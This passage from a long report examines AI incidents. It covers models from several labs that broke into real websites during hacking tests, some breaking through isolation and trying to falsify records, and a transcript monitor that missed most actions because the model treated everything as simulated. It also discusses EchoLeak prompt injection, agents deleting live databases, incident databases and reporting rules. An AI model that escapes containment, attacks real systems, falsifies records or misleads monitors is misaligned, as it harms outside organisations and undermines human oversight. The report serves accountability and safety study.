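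Irregular also found that OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that shared a name with the fictional company in the exercise, much as Opus 4.7 had done. Both incidents happened in tests at the same supplier. Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions in August and September, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

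### Failed isolation or a misaligned model

Some security specialists see these incidents mainly as failures to isolate the tests. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar calls the Hugging Face attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

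Anthropic's incidents needed both an open internet connection and a model that would misuse it, so removing either would have prevented them. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. If it had stopped there, the open connection would have done no harm.

Human decisions and model behaviour contributed to different degrees in each case. At AISI, isolation did not fail, because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. The test design still contributed, since according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had not told the agents what they were prohibited from doing there. At Anthropic, someone had left the connection open by mistake. OpenAI's agents had no open connection and had to break through the isolation barriers themselves. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded this was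 as much a failure of alignment as of security.

A model's biased reasoning can also weaken the defences around it. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts after the event, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50%. The layers of defence in Reason's model are supposed to fail independently, but here the same error passed through two of them.

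Isolation is the quicker fix for a test, since engineers can check a network connection more easily than a model's judgment. It helps little once a model is on sale, because customers' agents often need the internet. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything, and relies on other safeguards there. Its filters for blocking hacking requests would have stopped all three incidents it tested. A separate safeguard for its coding agent, which checks each action before it happens, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that run looked so much like a normal exercise.

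## How often such accidents happen and repeat

The deleted databases and the break-ins during tests show that AI-linked accidents repeat, but it is much harder to say how often. Three public collections record them, and the largest has a total more than ten times that of the second largest.

### Three collections

The AI Incident Database was created to help stop AI failures from repeating. McGregor (2021), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that companies kept making the same mistakes because the field had no collective memory, whereas aviation had learned from shared records of its accidents. Anyone can submit a source document, called a report, which editors attach to an incident, meaning a single event that caused or nearly caused harm. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors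 to check that there was a specific event, that the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without the AI system, and that at least one source supports the account. Editors do not investigate whether the account is true. Their title for the 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, for example, attributes to the driver the claim that driver assistance was on.

The OECD's monitor selects cases automatically from the news. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then pick out the incidents and hazards from the roughly 1,000 events a day that relate to AI.

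The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) grew out of a list kept by Charlie Pownall, who works in reputation management. People choose its cases by hand. Tuovinen notes that it is not limited to AI, so it can include a scheme like Robodebt.

| Collection | What it counts | Recent figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD monitor | News events involving harm or plausible harm | About 19,533 in early December 2026 |
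| AI Incident Database, incidents | Harmful or nearly harmful events | 1,366 in March 2026 |
| AI Incident Database, reports | Documents about those events | 6,173 in May 2026 |

The first figure comes from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the second from Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, and the third from McGregor (2026), *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. By late September, the newest case on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1697. The database probably holds slightly fewer cases than that, because editors retire a number when they merge two entries.

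### Why the totals differ

Part of the gap comes from what counts as one event. In March the AI Incident Database had about four reports per incident. Its third entry combined 18 reports about two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in total, into one incident.

The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones are likely to become separate events. The monitor could therefore count the crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, the jury's verdict and the judge's later ruling as three events, while the AI Incident Database would attach stories about all of them to one incident. The monitor's list for 1 December 2026 also appears to count a break-in at Canadian government networks twice, once in its own entry and once in an entry that includes an unrelated British test on a simulated network.

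The definitions differ too. Of 17 entries with that date in the monitor, six were hazards, in which nothing had yet gone wrong. These hazards included a forecast that advanced AI would make asset prices collapse and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors to leave out forecasts and speculative scenarios.

Most of the other 11 entries involved deliberate acts, such as cyberattacks and faked pictures of celebrities. The AI Incident Database also includes deliberate harm. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) placed 64 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 under scams, political influence operations or fake sexual images, so neither total counts only accidents.

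MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that an AI model, after researchers refined its instructions, classified a pilot sample of incidents about as consistently as people did. Automatic sorting may therefore not be the weak point. However, even a perfectly consistent model would count an orbital data centre as an incident if its instructions included hazards.

### Deaths in the databases

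Deaths should be easier to count because they are unambiguous and get more reporting. Tuovinen searched the AI Incident Database and AIAAC for words such as "fatal", "kill" and "suicide", added cases the OECD had labelled as deaths, and sorted the results into five categories.

Robots were by far the largest category, with more than 50 incidents. Well over 30 involved self-driving or partly self-driving cars, mostly Teslas, and about 15 involved weapons or other military uses. But many of the robots had no AI. Conventional programs usually control industrial robots, surgeons operate surgical robots remotely, and people were flying some of the armed drones. In many of the Tesla cases, it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. It would therefore be wrong to say that AI robots caused 50 deaths, and Tuovinen doesn't say how many cases would meet a stricter definition.

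The other four categories were much smaller:

- Essential services included a gunshot detector linked to a police raid in which a teenager died, and a system that ranked patients waiting for a liver. The part played by AI was again sometimes unclear.
- Hazardous guidance included deaths after people followed directions from a navigation app.
- Algorithmic recommendations covered deaths allegedly influenced by videos that social media platforms had promoted.
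- Conversational agents included two suicides in which people suspected that a chatbot had played a part.

One researcher did all the sorting, and Tuovinen calls the findings tentative. The last category is badly out of date, because families have since sued OpenAI over several more deaths.

### How the databases record a repeat

The AI Incident Database defines an incident variant as a separate event that involves the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm. The deletion of PocketOS's data in 2026 would not qualify as a variant of the Replit deletion in 2025, because a different agent did it. Editors could link the two only as related incidents. Counting variants would therefore miss much of the repetition that matters, in which one company has the same kind of accident that another had a year before. Even a repeat that qualifies may not add to the total, because editors may file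 it under the original incident.

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could link reports to incidents. Their program turns the text of each report and incident into a list of numbers, then ranks the incidents by how closely their lists match the report's. Using 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, it put the right incident among its top three suggestions 98% of the time, or 77% when it had only titles. That would save editors a lot of work, but the test covered matching several reports of one event. Recognising that two different events had the same cause is harder, and Russo and colleagues acknowledge that comparing wording can miss a shared cause. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), from the database's own team, have begun linking past incidents to systems now in use, where somebody can still act on the risk, in *Matching Incidents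 to Use Cases*.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a more specialised list, covering AI agents. It gathered 602 candidate cases from 17 kinds of source up to September 2026, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. In 92 of these, something went wrong without any attacker, and 87 of the 92 caused real harm. The Replit deletion is one of them.

The registry does not count repeats, although its stated purpose is to prevent them. Its most useful finding came when Kumar and colleagues compared its records with InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every test involves an attacker who plants instructions, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database during a routine job. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents and so has an interest in showing that existing tests are inadequate, but this gap is easy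 to check.

### Cases that never existed

Repetition is easier to measure in court filings. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing fake court decisions that ChatGPT had generated. News media worldwide covered the case, *Mata v. Avianca*, so lawyers have had little excuse since then for not knowing the danger.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The error is nearly the same each time, a judge has looked at it, and anybody can check whether a cited case exists. Business Insider broke the list down by year in May 2025:

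| Period | Rulings | Average per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 10 | Under 1 |
| 2024 | 37 | 3 |
| January to May 2025 | 73 | 15 |

By early November 2025 the list had about 500 rulings, according to The New York Times. Some of the later growth probably came from people who heard about the list and sent in older rulings. Judges and opposing lawyers had also learned to look for invented cases. Neither explanation seems enough to account for a rise from 37 rulings in a year to hundreds.

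The errors continued in 2026, even at firms with ample resources to check their work. Atherton's roundup includes an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, filed in April. In another case it lists, an Indian tribunal itself reportedly relied on invented precedents. The roundup lists at least nine such court cases among three months of additions, whereas Charlotin was finding several a day by late 2025. A general database can therefore show that an error recurs but still miss most of the cases.

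Even this list can't show whether lawyers are becoming more careless. The number of court cases did not rise fivefold between 2024 and 2025, so invented citations almost certainly became more common per filing. But many more people were using AI to write filings, and nobody knows how many filings they wrote with it. The share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases could have fallen even as the number of rulings rose sharply.

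### Why counts are not rates

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots, controllers and others can confidentially report mistakes and near misses. As Kumar and colleagues note, NASA warns that these reports can't be used to estimate how often a problem occurs or whether it is getting worse. People choose whether to report, and a campaign about one hazard can increase reports of it even if the hazard hasn't changed. NASA treats the number of reports as a minimum, since each event has at least one witness. The AI totals are not even a reliable minimum, because they include unproven allegations and, in the OECD's case, things that have not happened.

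Among cases in Kumar and colleagues' registry in which a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. These raw percentages are misleading if read as evidence that autonomy makes harm several times more likely.

| How the case became public | Assistants: cases with real harm | Fully autonomous agents: cases with real harm |
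| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure without an attacker | 4 of 4 | 13 of 16 |
| Attack or attempt in real use | 2 of 3 | 17 of 17 |
| Weakness disclosed to the maker | 1 of 57 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 7 of 83 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Most of the difference comes from the mix of cases. In 76 of the 83 assistant cases, researchers had found or demonstrated a weakness, which rarely hurts anyone. Among failures without an attacker, harm was slightly less common with autonomous agents than with assistants, though the numbers are tiny. These percentages are therefore not evidence that autonomy is dangerous, though it may well be.

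### What a denominator adds

Calculating an accident rate requires a denominator, such as the number of miles driven, and robotaxis are one of the few areas of AI with a good one. Atherton's roundup lists at least six incidents involving Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis. That count would be alarming for a fleet of ten cars but very low for one that drives millions of miles a month.

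In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers published a study of 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the cars' crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers on similar kinds of road in the same areas, which avoids the main flaw in Tesla's statistics. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, though it is fairly certain that there is one. The cars also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

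Waymo's study of its own cars was not independent, and neither was a separate study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found a similar reduction in injury claims. Critics also point out that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or exhausted and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. The results apply to the cities and roads where Waymo operated, not to snow or the motorways it had largely avoided.

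The study also provides little evidence about deaths, because they are so rare. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet is equally dangerous and deaths occur independently, its chance of driving *m* hundred million miles without one is e^(−1.2*m*). For 56.7 million miles this is about 51%, so even a record with no deaths would have been weak evidence that the fleet was safer. The chance drops below 5% only after about 250 million miles.

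A crash rate also leaves out other kinds of harm. According to the incident titles in Atherton's roundup, one Waymo car reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and another entered a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept away. Events like these can happen without a collision with anyone. A list of incidents is better than a rate for finding failures that nobody thought to measure.

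### Whether accidents are becoming more common

The AI Incident Database is growing faster. It added 101 incident numbers between August and October 2025, according to Atherton's roundup of that period, and 148 between May and July 2026. But at least 15 of the 148 came from Kosovo, because Atherton had decided to search the local press there. Another of the 148 was the arrest of Kimberlee Williams in 2021. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that figures for earlier years change too. A graph of incidents by year can therefore look different a year later.

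The OECD tries to correct for growing interest in AI by dividing incidents by all AI-related news events. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a January presentation of its data, described the resulting share as stable even though the number of incidents was rising. By December the monitor's website said the share had fallen. This makes it less likely that the rising totals reflect a sudden deterioration in AI systems. However, the OECD is dividing by news coverage rather than by how much AI is used, so a surge in stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share even if AI were no safer.

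The number of accidents depends on how much people use AI and how often that use causes an accident. If use doubles and the risk per use falls by a third, accidents still rise by a third. Use has grown enormously, and agents with access to live systems were rare before 2025, so the number of accidents has very probably risen. For most kinds of AI, nobody knows whether the risk per use has risen or fallen.

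Developers could work out the rate for some of these accidents, because they keep records of what their models do. Anthropic's July search, for example, found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, though that rate applies only to hacking tests. If the companies that run coding agents published their own counts of accidents and runs, outsiders could tell whether a growing list of deleted databases meant that agents were getting worse or only that there were more of them.

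## Who is blamed, who must report, and why lessons are lost

After an AI-linked accident, the companies involved usually hold the best evidence of what happened. Outsiders without that evidence still have to decide who was at fault, and the person nearest to the harm is the easiest to identify.

### The moral crumple zone

After analysing accidents with automated systems and the news coverage of them, Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system that they only partly controlled. The term refers to the part of a car that folds in a crash to absorb the impact. EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers who work in industry, points out that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral one protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

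One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the plane, killing all 228 people on board. Elish argues, in a passage quoted in *Unsafe at any AUC*, that the main causes lay in the interaction between the pilots and the automation, which no certificate covered. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so officially only the pilots could have failed.

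Elish claims that blame falls on the nearest human and that this human had little real control. The prosecution of Uber's test driver in Tempe fits the first part of this claim better than the second, since she could have put her phone away. The Dutch benefits scandal fits neither part well, because the tax office blamed the parents, who were not operating anything.

### What organisations do after an accident

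*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged official responses, meaning public statements by an organisation allegedly responsible for the system. They had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents, but only five of those reports were official statements that a company had volunteered. None of the five had enough technical detail to help another developer avoid the same failure.

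Most of the other reports described reactions from victims, parents or politicians, or quoted a company's answer to a journalist or regulator. In those answers, companies often blamed somebody else. When a program that predicts sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its maker had advertised, a company spokesperson replied that customers could tailor it.

Incidents in which one organisation had both built and run the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a tagged response, even though it is clear in these cases which company to ask. That 33% is about 16 incidents, and many of the tagged responses did not come from the responsible company, so the comparison is weak evidence about how companies behave.

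Richards and colleagues also found a counterexample to Elish's claim. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car, journalists blamed Tesla rather than the driver, noting that it was the third reported crash of this kind into an emergency vehicle. Repetition may shift blame from the operator to the manufacturer, because driver carelessness becomes a less convincing explanation with each crash.

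The second study, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), looks more encouraging at first. It used a language model to extract the reported responses from one news article for each of 9,705 entries in three incident collections. The model found and classified responses in 6,893 entries. Investigations were the most common response, appearing in 30 to 43% of these entries, depending on the collection. Explicit denials appeared in only 3.3 to 4.4%.

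These figures probably make organisations look more responsive than they are. An announced investigation counts even if nobody carried it out. A company that stays silent rarely makes the news, so Popchanovska and colleagues expect their figure for denial to be too low. Articles also tend to cover lawsuits and fines, while engineers may fix a fault without telling anyone.

Neither study counted how often the nearest operator took the blame, so the evidence for the moral crumple zone is still mainly individual cases. The studies do show that companies seldom publish explanations that others could learn from.

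### Lessons that organisations keep failing to learn

*Unsafe at any AUC*, by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and three colleagues, compares AI development with earlier disasters, from Chernobyl to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It identifies six recurring problems: organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, constantly rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators and users.

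People can miss a risk even when they are looking for it. An American health care model was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but it measured need by the past cost of their care. Less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill the Black patients were. Its developers were worried about bias but did not see that the cost measure introduced it.

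Silicon Valley Bank shows how incentives can undermine a working warning system. A stress test by the bank's risk department showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The department then changed core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

The paper also argues that software companies often cannot trace responsibility, meaning they cannot follow a system's behaviour back to the requirement or decision that produced it. Programmers' tools automatically record every change to the code, but the reasons for a change often survive only in scattered notes. Anthropic, for example, attributed the open internet connection in its hacking tests to a "misunderstanding" with its supplier. A signed record of who was responsible for isolating the machines might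 have exposed the misunderstanding before the tests began.

More paperwork alone would not solve this, because people can fill in forms without reducing any risk. Appointing an official critic often achieves little, since colleagues may treat the objections as a formality. In the paper's more promising example, engineers who keep large websites running agree with managers in advance on an "error budget", the amount of downtime a service is allowed. If the service exceeds it, new launches stop, and a manager who overrides the rule has to account for the decision. OpenAI had no comparable rule when it overrode its expert testers' doubts in April 2025.

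Like Macrae's framework for the Tempe crash, the comparison starts from failures, and it does not estimate how much each habit raises the risk.

### Whether the model itself can be a cause

*Unsafe at any AUC* also rejects much of what AI companies call safety research. Aligning a model with its developers' wishes, testing it against benchmarks and adding filters all improve a component, but safety is a property of the whole system in use. For example, a face recognition program that makes fewer errors may make harmful surveillance more effective. The paper rejects even the question of risk "from AI", arguing that the question distracts from harms that are already happening.

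The break-ins during hacking tests are the best evidence against this. Better organisation would have closed Anthropic's internet connection, but the model would still have been disposed to attack and would have looked for another gap. Mythos 5 attacked just as often in replays with added signs that the internet was real, and OpenAI's agents did not need an open connection.

Defenders of the paper could answer that organisations also choose how to train their models, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and OpenAI with the flattering version of ChatGPT. But neither company predicted how its choices would make the model behave, so managers need to test the model to learn what their decisions have produced. The paper does not dismiss such testing entirely, so its objection is strongest against companies that treat a good test score as proof of safety.

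### The Cruise crash, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the road, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and drove away. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was designed to pull over. As it did so, it dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

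Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, so the rule was reasonable, but the software applied it to a situation it had misclassified. In Reason's terms, this was a mistake. A human driver who had just hit somebody would probably have got out to look.

Cruise staff knew about the second movement by the next morning. That day they met officials from NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles and played a video of the whole event, but did not mention the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA and showed journalists a clip that ended before the car moved again. The California department said it learned of the second movement from another government agency.

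Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Federal prosecutors took a harsher view. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million.

The other consequences were much larger. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing both safety and misrepresentation. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country, recalled 950 cars to update their software, lost its chief executive and dismissed about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Because the suspension had two grounds, nobody can say whether the crash alone would have ended the business.

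The car had no driver to blame, so responsibility fell on Cruise. But regulators had to rely on the company to tell them what its car had done. They found out within weeks because there was a video and two agencies compared what they knew. In many accidents with AI agents, there is no video and no second agency to check with.

### What an investigator of an AI agent would need to see

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods for investigating human error in aviation. It sorts causes into three groups. System factors come from development, such as training data or the standing instructions the agent receives. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request or access to more tools than the job requires. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term describes behaviour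 and does not assume a human-like mind. Investigators using this framework treat the agent's own error as a cause and also look for what led to it.

The following table applies their three kinds of evidence to the deletion of PocketOS's live data in April 2026.

| Evidence | What it includes | What it could settle at PocketOS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity logs | Prompts, written reasoning, commands and the replies to them | Whether the agent saw any sign that the volume held live data |
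| System documentation and access | The exact model version, recent changes, and the code linking the model to its tools | Whether Cursor's guardrails worked as designed |
| Tool information | Permissions, instructions, errors and the tool's state | What Railway's token allowed and whether anything warned the agent |

No single company holds all of this, so an investigator would need the cooperation of Anthropic, Cursor and Railway.

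Missing evidence can make it impossible to choose a remedy. In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an e-mail with hidden instructions make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues note that outsiders cannot tell whether Copilot failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or recognised them and complied anyway. Better detection would address the first problem, but fixing the second would mean changing how the model responds to instructions it already recognises as malicious. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but outsiders cannot judge how much risk remains without the logs and details of the fix.

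Evidence can also disappear. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic by default kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing. To reconstruct an accident, an investigator needs the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn. Longer storage helps investigators but leaves more private data at risk, so the framework suggests keeping full logs for a limited period and extending that period after an incident or where the stakes are high.

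*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found gaps at every stage between an accident and the lessons from it. Unlike aviation, AI has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses. Companies have no common way to rank the severity of an alert. Automatic monitoring also misses many incidents. In one study of AI cloud services, people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

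Even the reporting forms are unclear. The European Commission's template has a field for an incident's "end date", which could mean the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues attribute such problems to a lack of agreement about whether a report should explain an accident or only alert investigators. A short alert is more realistic within a few days, but others learn little from it unless an investigation follows.

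### Who must report in December 2026

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide them | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | Duties for these systems postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Their developers | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
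| NHTSA's standing order | Makers and operators of automated and driver-assisted cars | Crashes involving a death, a trip to hospital, an injured pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag | 5 days | Amended in June 2025; the deadline was previously 1 day |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |

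The postponement matters because police forces and benefits offices use many high-risk systems, as in the face recognition and Dutch cases. The amendment that introduced the delay took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The EU's definition of a serious incident lists much the same kinds of harm as the OECD's definition of an AI incident, but most of these harms must be serious to count, and near misses do not count. The EU definition could cover a suicide linked to a chatbot, but a company that disputes the link may also dispute that it had to report, and courts may take years to settle the question.

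California's definition is narrower in most respects. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it has four categories. The first two are stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, and both count only if somebody is injured or killed. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is the only one that can apply before any harm occurs. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception.

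OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so only the fourth category could plausibly apply. Some agents tried to falsify records, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. It is much less clear whether this materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, so the same question would arise there. The deletion of PocketOS's data probably falls outside all four rules in the table.

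### The Commission's planned investigations

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the 2026 break-ins. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

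Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies first handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's requests to AI developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also wants to know whether the break-ins affected any organisations based in the EU.

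The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test, and some lawyers think it does not. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That reading makes practical sense, since the damage to another company's server is the same whether or not the model is on sale, but the Commission would have to reconcile it with the exemption. If the Commission succeeds, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

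A regulator that can fine a company can compel it to answer questions, but the risk of a fine gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the answers short, which makes it harder to learn from them.

### Whether AI needs its own accident investigator

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB, which investigated the Uber and Tesla crashes. The NTSB cannot fine or prosecute anyone, and American law keeps its conclusions about causes out of civil lawsuits, so companies have somewhat less to fear from cooperating. It can also demand evidence, and the public learned far more from its reports on Tempe and Mountain View than from the companies, including how the software behaved second by second.

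A permanent body could also retain what it learned from earlier accidents. Richards and colleagues point out that aviation's shared databases depend on the work of specialist investigators, which AI's databases lack. Before PocketOS lost its live data, an investigator who had studied the Replit database deletion of July 2025 could have asked other companies whether their agents could reach live data.

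The most serious objection to a new AI board is that AI is not one industry. Investigating a crash, a wrongful arrest and an unlawful debt requires different experts, who may already work elsewhere. The NTSB, for example, understands cars better than a new board would. Developers would also object to handing over trade secrets, and a detailed report on a break-in could help the next attacker. Good recommendations don't guarantee change either. Tesla, for example, failed for a long time to answer the NTSB.

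The US Cyber Safety Review Board illustrates the political risk. The government set it up in 2022 to study major hacking incidents, and in 2024 it published a report that harshly criticized Microsoft's security after hackers broke into US officials' e-mail. But the board could not compel evidence, and several members worked for technology companies, which raised concerns about conflicts of interest. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members while they were investigating a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone companies.

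These objections are stronger against a board for every AI-linked accident than against a small one for accidents that no existing agency investigates. Break-ins by AI agents are the clearest example. Outside researchers, including those at METR, have so far had only the access that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to give them. A board with a legal right to logs and old model versions would not need either company's permission. Legislators would still have to protect the board's budget and members from the government that appointed those members.
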